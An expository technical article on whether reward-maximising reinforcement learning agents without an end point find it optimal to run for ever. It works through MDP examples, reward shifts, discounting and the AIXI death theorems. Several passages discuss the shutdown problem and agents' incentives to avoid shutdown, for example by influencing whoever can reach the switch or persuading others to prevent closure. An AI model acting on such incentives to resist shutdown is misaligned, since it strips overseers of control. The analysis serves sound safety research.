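# Whether reward maximisers without an end point treat going on for ever as optimal

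## What does it mean for an objective to have no end point?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a system, called an agent, by reward. The agent takes an action, receives a number as its reward, and over many trials shifts towards actions that bring larger numbers. Researchers have used the method to build programs that play backgammon and Go, to control simulated robots and to train language models. Unlike a game of Go, many tasks have no end point. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) lists inventory management, content recommendation and portfolio management as examples. In such tasks, rewards keep arriving for as long as the agent runs.

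Suppose an agent maximises reward and nothing in its objective marks when the work is done. Is it best, by the agent's own measure, to go on for ever? A familiar argument about the risks of AI relies on an answer close to yes. Thorstad (2026) sets out the argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* in order to criticise it. The argument is that staying in operation helps with so many goals that agents with very different goals would all tend to avoid shutdown. Whether the answer is right depends a good deal on what "end", "stop" and "best" mean, and people use all three words loosely.

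### The agent and its environment

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. One example is a robot that cleans an office corridor. At each time step the world is in one of three states: the floor is dirty, the floor is clean, or the robot is off. While it is on, the robot has two actions, "clean" and "switch off". Cleaning a dirty floor works nine times in ten. People walk through the corridor, so if the robot chooses "clean" when the floor is already clean, there is a one in ten chance that the floor will be dirty at the next step. Once the robot switches off, it stays off. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next, so it makes no difference how the floor became dirty.

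After each action the robot receives a reward, a single number. It gets 1 whenever it cleans a dirty floor, and it loses *c* on every step that it runs, to account for electricity. Switching off gives a reward of 0. The designer chooses *c*, and could have chosen a quite different reward, such as one for every minute the floor stays clean, without changing the states or the actions.

What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, possibly weighted. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a long survey of the field, writes it in the usual way:

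G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces a reward's weight with each step of delay. At γ = 1, every reward counts in full. For tasks that may run for ever, Murphy replaces the sum with the average reward per step. The horizon is the number of future steps that count towards the return, and it can be finite (the next thousand steps, for example) or infinite.

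A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state. For the robot, "clean until the floor is clean, then switch off" and "always clean" are two different policies. Because the result depends partly on chance, each policy has an expected return, which is its average return over all possible outcomes. Under the first policy, starting from a dirty floor and with γ = 1, the robot needs 10/9 steps on average to clean the floor and receives the reward of 1 once, so its expected return is 1 − (10/9)*c*. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Optimality is therefore a relation between a policy, an environment and a reward. A policy can be optimal even if the designers would dislike the result or no training method would find it.

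The off state is a terminal state, meaning one that ends the run. Murphy defines a terminal state as one that leads only to itself, with a reward of 0. *A Notation for Markov Decision Processes* (2015) distinguishes the absorbing state, in which the agent stays for ever, from the terminal states that always lead into it, but the distinction doesn't matter for most purposes. A run that ends has the same return as one that continues for ever with rewards of 0 from that point on. If the robot receives 1, 0 and 1 and then switches off, its undiscounted return is 2, whether one adds up only those three rewards or also includes the infinitely many zeros that follow.

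This convention has a consequence that is easy to miss. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) studies idealised agents whose model of the world may give some probability to there being no next observation at all. The paper proves that every policy has the same value in such a world as in one with an explicit "death state" that pays zero. The agent thus behaves as if death had a reward of 0, "even though that value is nowhere explicitly represented". Zero is a definite position on the scale, above a stream of losses and below a stream of gains. (The reading is open to dispute. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it the mainstream view and offers another, on which the missing probability expresses the agent's ignorance of what comes next.)

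The model also applies only to goals that can be expressed as one number per step, added up over time. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that this is possible only for preferences that satisfy five axioms, one of which requires that any two outcomes be comparable. Someone who thinks that happiness and justice have no common measure has goals that no such reward can express. The question of whether going on for ever is optimal concerns agents whose goals can be expressed this way.

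### Where the end can be missing

Someone who calls the cleaning robot's job open-ended might mean that its objective counts rewards for ever, that its environment has no terminal state, or that the robot has no action that would stop it. Any one of these can be true without the others.

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) gives the clearest demonstration. It proposes describing the environment and the objective separately. Its smallest example is a chain of three states, in which the agent loses 1 point per step and reaches its goal by stepping right from the last state. The textbook description adds an absorbing state beyond the goal, from which somebody has to "teleport" the agent back to the start. In White's version, the step to the right leads straight back to the first state, and the discount factor for that step is 0, so nothing after it counts towards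 the return. Both descriptions give the same return, but in White's the objective ends even though the agent goes round for ever in an environment with no terminal state. The cleaning robot could likewise have an objective in which nothing counts after the floor first comes clean, even if nobody had built it an off switch.

An interruption in the environment, such as a fall or a time limit, may or may not end the objective, and this affects how trained policies behave. In the usual simulations of walking robots, a fall ends both the episode and the return. In Wan and colleagues' version, the simulator still put the robot back in its starting position after a fall, but it subtracted 10 points and kept counting later rewards. They also removed the time limit, which ends a simulated run after a set number of steps. Policies trained under this objective did better on the continuing task than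 policies that the same algorithms had learned from the episodic version, and they did so by choosing actions that earned more and led to more frequent resets.

An agent can choose to stop only if stopping is one of its available actions. If the office keeps the robot's only switch high on a wall, out of the robot's reach, the off state exists but the robot cannot choose it. Whether continuing beats stopping then does not directly affect what the robot does, though it may still matter indirectly if the robot can influence the people who reach the switch. Wan and colleagues describe the opposite arrangement, in which a house-cleaning robot that gets stuck in cables can ask for somebody to put it back on its charging dock. That robot decides when to break off and has to weigh what it would lose by doing so.

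An agent may never stop, even if its objective has a well-defined end. White computed policies for a simulated taxi that loses about 1 point per step and has to carry a passenger from one platform to another. The objective had an end in both versions of the task. In one, she attached the end to a state, the taxi standing at the pick-up platform with the passenger aboard. The taxi then stayed around that platform indefinitely and never delivered the passenger. Each return to the platform cut off future losses, so going back lost fewer points than driving to the destination. When she instead attached the end to the act of picking the passenger up, the taxi made its delivery.

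The question becomes interesting when an agent can switch itself off, but its objective counts reward for ever and doesn't specify when it should stop.

### What counts as stopping

Finishing a task is a fact about the world outside the agent, such as the corridor being clean. The robot may be on or off when that happens. It may keep sweeping a clean floor, or switch off and leave the dirt where it is. The model links completion to the off state only if the designer builds in that link. Abel and colleagues complain that their field treats learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop learning. Even then, the agent can keep acting, as a backgammon program does when it keeps playing after its training ends.

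Shutdown means ending the agent's operation, whether the agent does this itself or others do it. Most of the literature is about shutdown by others. Thorstad traces how researchers narrowed what they require of an agent. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues asked for agents that tolerate or assist attempts to alter them or turn them off, do not deceive their programmers, repair broken safety measures and preserve the programmers' ability to correct them. In 2024 Elliott Thornley asked for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad replaces the button with a request, limits the requirement to stated circumstances, and drops the ban on causing shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

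These definitions all concern how an agent responds to somebody else's decision, not how long it would run if left alone. An agent disposed to clean for ever might still stop as soon as anyone asks, while an agent whose job has a clear end after an hour might resist every interruption until then.

A third meaning comes from the mathematics of optimal stopping, where stopping is a single final act. The textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* describes a sequence of observations, after each of which you may either stop and take a known payoff or go on to the next. A house seller who receives one offer a day, and pays a fixed cost for each day of waiting, stops by accepting an offer. An author who pays for each round of proofreading, and for each misprint left in the text, stops by sending the manuscript to the printer. A program that works on a question and eventually submits an answer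 faces the same kind of decision as the author.

The house seller's payoffs are nearly the reverse of the robot's. The robot earns rewards while it runs and gets nothing for switching off, whereas the seller has only costs until the sale. The problem must also specify the payoff for never stopping separately. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* sets it at minus infinity for the house seller. It is 1/2 for someone who watches tosses of a fair coin and may stop at any time to collect the proportion of heads so far, since that proportion tends to 1/2. Stopping need not mean that activity ceases. In one of the book's medical examples, a doctor tries a new treatment on patient after patient, and "stopping" means switching to the standard treatment for everyone who remains.

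### The claim, stated exactly

The claim under examination is that, in every reachable situation where the agent could stop, at least one policy that does not stop at that step has a higher expected return from then on than stopping does. Stopping gives the cleaning robot a return of 0, so the claim holds for the robot if, whether the floor is dirty or clean, some policy that begins with "clean" has an expected return above 0. Whether such a policy exists depends on *c* and on how the objective weighs later rewards.

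The claim does not require that anyone reward the robot for being on. The electricity charge penalises it for that, but continuing can still be worth more purely as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of a person who dislikes vegetables but eats them for another reason. That paper, like much of the literature, calls a goal "terminal" if it is an end in itself. This sense of the word is unrelated to terminal states, so an agent's terminal goal may never terminate.

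"Some way of continuing" also includes cleaning for one more step and then switching off, so the claim doesn't imply that never stopping is best. That follows only if an optimal policy exists. If one does, and stopping is worse than some alternative in every situation, then the optimal policy never stops. Abel and colleagues treat it as well known that every MDP has an optimal policy, but the theorem needs conditions, such as finitely many states and actions together with a discount factor below 1. Without those conditions, the inference can fail. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes an example by the philosopher John Pollock, a bottle of "EverBetter Wine" that improves with age without limit. It is better to wait on any given day, but someone who always waits never drinks the wine. The claim is true here, yet never stopping is the worst plan available. The claim that no best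 stopping time exists is therefore a separate one, and a person can accept either claim for a particular problem while rejecting the other.

The claim is about returns and the policies that would achieve them. Training may not find those policies, so readers also go wrong when they infer that a system trained on such an objective will refuse to stop. Wan and colleagues gave four standard algorithms a simulated humanoid lying on the ground and rewarded mainly the height of its torso, with no resets and 3 million steps of practice in each of ten runs. The humanoid could get from any position to any other. None of the algorithms learned to perform reasonably well in most of its runs, and in a representative run with one of them the humanoid stayed for long periods in a small range of low positions that earned little reward. Similarly, even if the best policy for the cleaning robot were proved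 never to switch off, a trained robot might do so. A trained robot might also carry on when the optimal policy would have switched off.

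## When is continuing worth more than stopping?

For the cleaning robot, the answer depends on the electricity charge *c*. If electricity is free, the robot gets 1 each time it cleans a dirty floor and 0 on every other step. Switching off gives a return of 0. Continuing can't give less than that, because no reward is negative, and it gives more because the floor will eventually get dirty again. If *c* is 2, the robot loses at least 1 on every step, even when it cleans successfully, so its best policy is to switch off at once.

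Both results follow from general rules that hold whenever the terminal state gives a reward of 0 for ever. If no reward is ever negative, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and it is strictly better if there is any chance of a positive reward later. If every reward before the terminal state is negative, the agent should stop at once if it can. If it has to reach an exit first, it should take the route with the smallest total penalty, which is the quickest route when every step has the same penalty. Dynamic programming, the mathematics of finding the best policy from the values of later states, has a separate theory for each case. David Blackwell's *Positive Dynamic Programming* (1967) is the classic treatment of rewards that are never negative, and Ralph Strauch's *Negative Dynamic Programming* (1966) covers rewards that are never positive.

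When *c* lies between 0 and 1, the robot can receive both positive and negative rewards, and the rules no longer determine whether it should continue. With γ = 1 and a clean floor, a robot that keeps running waits 10 steps on average for new dirt and then needs another 10/9 steps to remove it. It is charged for about 11 steps for each reward of 1, so continuing is worthwhile only if *c* is below 0.09. If the floor is already dirty, the robot doesn't have to wait, and cleaning is worthwhile if *c* is below 0.9. At a charge of 0.05, then, the robot does best to clean for ever. At 0.5 it should clean a dirty floor once and switch off, and at 0.95 it should switch off without cleaning. Continuing is therefore always better than stopping for this robot only if electricity costs less than 0.09 per step.

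### Adding a constant to every reward

If a task pays 10 on completion and costs 1 per step, an agent that could finish in either 5 steps or 50 does better to finish quickly, because the returns are 10 − 5 = 5 and 10 − 50 = −40. If the designer then adds 2 to the reward for every step to avoid negative numbers, each step brings a net gain of 1. The returns become 15 and 60, so the slow run is now better by 45.

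A run of *T* steps has a return of 10 − *T*, and adding a constant *k* to the reward for each step changes this to 10 + (*k* − 1)*T*. If *k* is below 1, shorter runs are better. If *k* is 1, the agent has no reason to prefer a shorter or longer run, and if *k* is above 1, every extra step increases the return. In that case, an agent that can put off finishing for ever can increase its return without limit, so the 10 points for completing the task no longer give it a reason to finish.

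Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number does not cause this problem. Doubling them gives returns of 10 and −80, so the quick run still has the higher return. Adding a constant is also harmless if all runs have the same length. If both runs had to last 50 steps, the extra 2 per step would add 100 to each, leaving the difference between them unchanged. The problem arises because the designer has raised the reward for every step of work by 2 but left the reward in the terminal state at 0. Finishing is now 2 points per step worse, relative to working, than before.

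Giving the same constant reward in the terminal state fixes the problem. Suppose both runs are counted over 50 steps, and the agent that finishes after 5 steps receives 2 on each of the remaining 45. Its return is 15 + 90 = 105, against 60 for the slow run, so the quick run leads by 45 again. If rewards count for ever, the terminal state must also give the constant for ever, and the sum is finite only if the discount factor γ is below 1. The endless rewards are then equivalent to a single reward of 2/(1 − γ) at the first step after the end, which is 200 at γ = 0.99. The designer needs this full amount, twenty times the reward for completing the task, to restore the original preferences.

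### A grid with two exits

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has a standard example of how the reward per step changes the best policy. A robot moves about a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall in one of the inner squares. Two squares are exits. Entering one gives a reward of 1, entering the other gives −1, and either one ends the run. Every other square gives the same small reward, R. The robot moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slips to the left or right of that direction with probability 0.1 each. If it bumps into a wall, it stays where it is.

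The University of Waterloo course notes *CS 486/686 Lecture 21 Markov Decision Process* list the optimal policies for this grid, starting with undiscounted sums of reward. *Sequential decision problems and MDPs*, lecture slides adapted from Russell's, adds the range around −0.04, the textbook's usual value.

| Reward per step, R | Optimal policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the one that pays −1 |
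| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 exit and risk slipping into the −1 exit |
| −0.0480 to −0.0274 | Take the long way round where the short way passes the −1 exit |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all, even if that means pushing against a wall until a slip carries the robot sideways |
| Above 0 | Stay away from both exits for ever |

(The slides put the lower end of the range just below zero at −0.0218 instead of −0.0221. The ranges also leave gaps, in which slightly different policies are best.)

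The rows with negative rewards differ in how much risk the robot should accept to save time, but the run ends under all of these policies. When R is positive, the run never ends, because the robot can avoid the exits with certainty. Only three squares border an exit, and each has one completely safe direction. In the corner above the −1 exit, for example, the robot can push up against the outer wall. It then either stays put or slips left, but cannot slip down into the exit. From any other square, no single move can end the run, so all four directions are equally good and the robot wanders about, collecting R for ever.

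Whether the reward for each step, R, is −0.02 or 0.02, the robot pushes against a wall when it is next to the −1 exit. The only change of direction that matters is in the square beside the +1 exit, where the robot steps into the exit at R = −0.02 but heads the opposite way at R = 0.02. Adding 0.04 to the reward for each step therefore turns a robot that always finishes into one that never does, even though the reward for finishing is unchanged.

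aimacode's *Making Complex Decisions*, a notebook that accompanies the textbook, has a program compute the policy for R = 4, and the result keeps the robot away from both exits. With the notebook's discount factor of 0.9, staying in the grid for ever is worth 40, while the better exit is worth 1. That is a wide margin. The table's dividing line at exactly zero applies only without discounting, since a discounting agent might give up a very small reward per step for an immediate payment of 1.

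### Death as missing probability

The grid's designer chose where the exits were and the reward for reaching each one, but nobody makes those choices in the model that Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The agent in that model is AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a general-purpose agent, which considers all the environments that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to simpler programs. Some of these programs get stuck and never produce another observation. No algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so AIXI has to keep them among its hypotheses, and the probabilities it assigns to the possible next observations may add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.97, Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the missing 0.03 as the probability that the agent dies at that step. It then receives no further observations,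 and since its policy chooses actions in response to observations, it takes no further actions either.

Theorem 5 shows that death in this sense is equivalent to a death state with a reward of 0. The proof uses a second environment in which the missing 0.03 becomes the probability of entering the death state. This adds a term to the formula for a policy's value for each step spent in that state, but the reward in each of these terms is 0, so they drop out.

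Theorems 7 and 8 concern an agent that knows its environment exactly and has an action available that would certainly kill it. The value of that fatal action is 0. Theorem 7 assumes that rewards are bounded and never negative, and that at least one action has a value other than 0. That value must be positive, so the agent prefers such an action to death. Theorem 8 assumes that all rewards are negative. Any action that leaves some chance of survival then has a negative value, because the agent may live to receive at least one more reward, so the agent takes the fatal action.

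If a designer moves the rewards from the range between 0 and 1 to the range between −1 and 0, death thus goes from being the worst possible outcome to being the best. Martin, Everitt and Hutter call this surprising because such a shift normally changes nothing in their theory, where a run that cannot end has the same discounted length under every policy. It is the designer's mistake from the 5-step and 50-step task again, but harder to notice, since the model contains no terminal state whose reward the designer might have remembered to change. The cure is also the same. The designer has to add an explicit death state and choose what it pays. (The paper also suggests using the reward range to build agents that seek their own shutdown.)

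Neither theorem covers actions that risk death without making it certain. An agent with positive rewards may still accept a large risk of death if the reward is high enough, and shifting every reward by the same amount changes how large a risk it accepts. Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes a "perilous" environment with two actions. One is safe and gives a reward of 1. The other gives 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is an even chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. Successive rewards are weighted by a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the dangerous one is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe one. Subtracting 1 from both rewards makes them 0 and 1. The safe policy is then worth 0 and the dangerous one 1/3, so the agent does better to accept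 an even chance of death at every step, even though no reward is negative.

An agent that has to learn about its environment can come to underestimate its risk of dying. Martin, Everitt and Hutter compare the true, risky environment with a safe version in which the probabilities have been scaled up to add to 1. Each time AIXI survives a step that could have killed it, the safe version becomes more credible relative to the truth, because only the agent's death could count against it, and a dead agent learns nothing. They prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying on the path it follows tends to zero, however dangerous that path is. AIXI may still believe in dangers it has never tried, since an agent that always stays back from the edge of a cliff gets no evidence about whether jumping is fatal. The reward attached to death therefore gradually stops influencing the agent's choices among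 risks it has often survived, but it can still affect how the agent judges the cliff.

All of this depends on treating missing probability as death, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. Probability goes missing because some programs produce no further output, which might equally be a defect in the agent's predictions. They therefore propose treating the missing probability as ignorance. The agent considers every probability distribution that divides the missing part among the possible continuations, and it judges each policy by the distribution under which that policy does worst. The missing part then counts as getting the lowest possible reward for ever, and that reward isn't necessarily 0.

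If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two readings agree, and an agent with non-negative rewards still avoids a total loss of probability. Otherwise they can lead to opposite actions. In the perilous environment the lowest reward is 1, so the agent counts on receiving 1 per step even after the worst has happened. The dangerous policy is then worth 4/3 and beats the safe one. Adding a constant to all the rewards no longer makes a difference, because every distribution that the agent considers describes a run that never ends. An agent with negative rewards also has no motive to seek the missing probability, since it counts as the worst reward for ever rather than as relief. Theorem 8's conclusion therefore depends on the death reading. Wyeth and Hutter concede that their own reading gives no inherent reason to assume the worst. Their doubt applies only to models in which the probabilities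 fall short of 1, so it doesn't affect the cleaning robot or the grid, where the end is an ordinary state and the designer has set its reward.

### Survival bias in imitation learning

The same effect has appeared in trained systems. Adversarial imitation learning trains an agent to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations, without a hand-written reward. A second program, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's moves from the agent's, and the agent receives a reward for moves that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a move is the expert's. Two popular formulas for the reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both increase with D, so both give better imitation a higher reward.

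Positive and negative reward formulas are not interchangeable when runs can end. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the usual algorithms gave the state after the end of a run a reward of 0 by default. The agent therefore gains by keeping the run going under the positive formula and by ending it under the negative one. Later work, including *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), calls these effects survival bias and termination bias.

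Their smallest example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. An agent could instead step back from the second state to the first, then repeat the expert's route. With a fully trained discriminator and the positive formula, the expert's first move earns about 0.3 and its move to the goal about 0.477, while the step back, which the expert never makes, earns about 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route has a return of about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06, so the agent scores higher for imitation by taking the detour than by copying the expert. The direct route would have the higher return only if the first move earned less than about 0.01.

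Kostrikov and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward's sign in an experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose run ends if it falls over. They used an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every move, so the reward was a positive constant that contained no information about the expert. Trained on this reward alone, Hopper reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's recorded actions directly. Staying upright prolonged the run, and each extra step added reward. A good score on this type of task is therefore weak evidence that an imitation method has learned anything from the demonstrations.

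The same formula did harm on tasks that reward speed. A simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. With the positive formula and the usual reward of zero after the run ends, the agent completely failed to recover the expert's behaviour from 600 demonstrations. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign, but it doesn't avoid the problem. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's clumsy moves from the expert's, so most rewards are negative, and agents commonly learned to finish the run early instead of imitating the expert.

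These results come from particular learning algorithms, and training could have failed to find the policies that the rewards favoured, as it did with the humanoid on the ground. But here the trained agents largely moved in the direction that the calculated returns predict.

Kostrikov and colleagues proposed a version of giving a constant reward in the terminal state, in which the algorithm learns the amount. They added this state, with a marker to identify it, to the end of the recorded runs of both expert and agent, and let the discriminator score it like any other state. The terminal state earns a high reward if the expert tends to finish and the agent doesn't, and a low one if the expert keeps going while the agent falls over. With this change, the robot arm learned quickly even from noisy human demonstrations. The researchers also tried replacing the endless stream of rewards after the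 end with an equivalent single reward, but this was much less stable in practice.

The remedy has drawbacks. It turns a finite-horizon task into an infinite-horizon one, as *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes, and someone has to modify each environment to include the extra state. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* adds that the remedy does not handle tasks that can end in several ways, only some of which count as success. For example, a run might end when a robot arm reaches a block or knocks it off the table. In Kostrikov and colleagues' implementation, the state after the end contains only the marker, so both endings lead to the same state and earn the same reward from then on.

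## How does the way of adding up future reward change the answer?

Suppose an agent runs a kiosk that earns 1 a day. On any morning it can sell the kiosk for 20 instead of opening it, and after that it receives nothing. The income and the price never change. Whether the agent should sell depends on which quantity it maximises: total reward (the undiscounted sum), discounted reward or average reward per day.

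| Way of adding up | Keep for ever | Sell today | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Infinite | 20 | Keep, if one may compare infinity with 20 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 20 | Sell |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 20 | Keep |
| Average reward | 1 per day | 0 per day | Keep |

### Stop at once or never

Let *r* be the daily income and *R* the price. The discounted return from never selling is

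V = r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ).

If the kiosk earns r per period and the discount factor is γ, keeping it for ever is worth V = r + γr + γ²r + …. Multiplying this series by γ gives the same series without its first term, so V − γV = r and V = r/(1 − γ). Keeping the kiosk for ever is therefore better than selling it today for R exactly when r/(1 − γ) > R, or equivalently when γ > 1 − r/R. With an income of 1 and a price of 20, the threshold is γ = 0.95.

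The agent could also run the kiosk for *n* days and then sell it. The return is then

r(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿR = (1 − γⁿ)V + γⁿR,

which is a weighted average of V and R, so it always lies between them. At γ = 0.99, for example, selling after 100 days is worth about 71, which is better than selling today (20) but worse than never selling (100). The best policy is thus to sell at once or never. At γ = 0.95 exactly, every plan is worth 20.

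This holds because the agent faces the same choice every morning, so a good reason to wait one day is also a good reason to wait for ever. The cleaning robot's situation changes, which is why its best policy can be to clean once and then switch off. The discount factor also matters much less to the robot, because it gets nothing for stopping. Starting from a clean floor, cleaning for ever is worth (0.09γ − *c*)/(1 − γ), so it beats switching off only if the charge *c* is below 0.09γ, instead of 0.09. At γ = 0.95, that lowers the limit only to about 0.086.

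Discounting can also give an agent a reason to finish, because it makes a reward worth less the later it comes. Suppose a language model receives 1 for a correct final answer to a maths problem and nothing for the reasoning before it. Without discounting, a long correct answer has the same return as a short one. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy maximises the chance of a correct answer and, among equally accurate policies, has the shortest successful answers on average. If γ is too low, a policy with shorter but less accurate answers may have a higher return. When they trained Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct with a suitable discount, its average answer to school maths problems fell from 218 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), while its accuracy stayed at 91%.

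### Discounting as a chance of being stopped

An agent can have a discounted objective without caring less about the future. Suppose the agent counts every day's income in full, but each evening there is a probability of 1 − γ that the council closes the kiosk without compensation. The agent receives a reward due in *t* days only if the kiosk survives *t* evenings, which has probability γᵗ. Its expected total reward therefore equals the discounted return. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give the examples of a robot being shut down and an engine failing.

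At γ = 0.95, the council has a one in twenty chance of closing the kiosk each evening, so if the agent never sells, the kiosk stays open for 20 days on average. The threshold formula therefore means that the agent should sell if the price is higher than the income it can expect before the council closes the kiosk.

A common measure of the effective horizon, or how far ahead a discounting agent looks, is 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 days here. Days beyond the twentieth still carry more than a third of the total weight, so this isn't a sharp limit. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, instead defines the effective horizon as the period that contains the first half of the total weight, which is about 14 days at γ = 0.95.

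An agent with a short effective horizon can still go on for ever. With γ = 0.95, for example, the agent looks about 20 days ahead. If the price were 10 instead of 20, it would keep the kiosk for ever, because each morning it would look about 20 days ahead again.

Dewanto and Gallagher point out that this interpretation may be inaccurate if the chance of termination depends on the state or on the agent's actions. If the agent could persuade the council to leave the kiosk alone, its model would need to treat closure as an ordinary move to a terminal state, and preventing closure could then have value. If γ alone represents the risk of closure, nothing the agent does affects that risk, so it has no reason to try to prevent closure. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) accepts discounting for economic problems and for systems that may terminate at any point, but argues that it is hard to justify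 in many realistic AI problems.

### Comparing infinite totals

Without discounting, the income from keeping the kiosk for ever adds up to infinity. The income from a kiosk that earns 2 a day also adds up to infinity, so comparing total rewards can't show that the second kiosk is better. Among plans that end in a sale, none is best, because selling after *n* days brings in *n* + 20, and waiting another day always brings in more.

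One solution is to compare running totals. A policy is overtaking optimal if, compared with any alternative, its running total is at least as high from some point on. An agent that keeps the kiosk matches the total of an immediate seller after 20 days and is ahead from then on. It also overtakes a seller who waits a year, but later. The kiosk that earns 2 a day likewise overtakes the one that earns 1. By this measure, any steady positive income is better than any finite price.

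But an overtaking-optimal policy may not exist. Jonsson (2017), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision problems*, describes an example with two plans. One gives rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0, repeating for ever, and the other gives *c* first and then follows the same sequence. If *c* is 1, the running totals are 2, 2, 4, 4 for the first plan and 1, 3, 3, 5 for the second, so the plan with the higher total changes at every step. A weaker criterion, average overtaking, averages the first plan's lead over time. That average is 1 − *c*, so the first plan is better if *c* is below 1.

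A result by Jonsson makes this choice less arbitrary. He sets out five conditions for comparing streams of undiscounted rewards, including that raising the reward in any single period makes a stream better and that swapping the rewards of two periods makes no difference. Suppose a criterion meets all five and is used to choose among policies whose actions depend only on the current state. In a finite problem, any policy it selects is also optimal among those policies by average overtaking.

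Another solution is to keep the discount factor, γ, below 1 and examine which policies are optimal as it approaches 1. A policy is Blackwell optimal, after the mathematician David Blackwell, if it is optimal at every discount factor sufficiently close to 1. Keeping the kiosk is the best policy at every γ above 0.95, so it is Blackwell optimal.

Every problem with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) summarise the proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. The discounted return of a policy with one fixed action for each state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The returns of two such policies are therefore equal either at every γ or at only finitely many values. Since there are finitely many of these policies, their ranking stays the same above some value of γ below 1, and the policy at the top of that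 ranking is Blackwell optimal.

Grand-Clément and Petrik define a "Blackwell discount factor" as a value of γ above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. For the kiosk it is 0.95, but if the price were a million days' income it would be 0.999999. If a designer sets γ to 0.99 to make an agent nearly indifferent to delay, the agent still does better by selling any kiosk for more than 100 days' income.

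In larger problems, γ may have to be even closer to 1. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, cite problems with *n* states in which the required value of 1/(1 − γ) is of the order of 2 to the power *n*/3, or about a million for 60 states. Dewanto and Gallagher found that learning converged more slowly at higher values of γ. A trained agent may therefore stop where the Blackwell-optimal policy would continue, either because its γ was too low or because it hadn't finished learning.

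### What average reward leaves out

A policy's average reward is its total reward over the first *T* days divided by *T*, as *T* grows without limit. Selling the kiosk gives an average of 20/*T*, which shrinks to 0, while keeping it gives an average of 1. Keeping it would still give the higher average if the price were a billion and the kiosk earned a penny a day. One-off costs also shrink to 0 when averaged, so an agent could pay a billion for that kiosk without lowering its average reward. Hutter describes the general problem that no finite initial stretch of rewards affects the average.

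Average reward also does not determine when to stop. Suppose the kiosk loses 1 a day and nobody will buy it, but the agent can close it at no cost. Running it for ever gives an average of −1, while closing it gives an average of 0, whether the agent does so today or in a thousand years. The agent therefore has a reason to close it at some point, but no reason to do so today rather than later.

Finishing a task has no effect on the average either. As Dewanto and Gallagher note, when every policy leads to a terminal state with zero reward, every policy has an average reward of 0. Suppose a cleaning robot faces a dirty floor and the electricity charge is 0.5. Its expected total reward is about 0.44 if it cleans the floor and then switches off, and 0 if it switches off at once, but the average reward is 0 in both cases.

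Researchers have therefore added tie-breaking rules. Among the policies with the best average, bias optimality prefers the one with the larger total over an initial stretch, according to *Decision-Theoretic Planning*. It is one of a series of increasingly strict criteria that Arthur Veinott published in 1969, starting with average reward and ending with Blackwell optimality. Under these rules, the robot would clean the floor before switching off, and the loss-making kiosk would close today. The decision about the profitable kiosk stays the same, because the averages already differ.

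### When the agent revises its plan to stop

With an ordinary discount factor, each further day of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same number, which is called geometric discounting. One alternative is for an agent to count the next ten days in full and ignore everything after them. If this agent owns the kiosk, selling today is worth 20 and keeping the kiosk for all ten days is worth 10. Its best plan is to earn 1 a day for nine days and sell on the tenth, which is worth 29.

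The next morning the agent again looks ten days ahead, and the best plan is again to sell on the last day. It puts off the sale every day and so never sells. Yet on any given day it values selling immediately twice as much as keeping the kiosk for all ten days.

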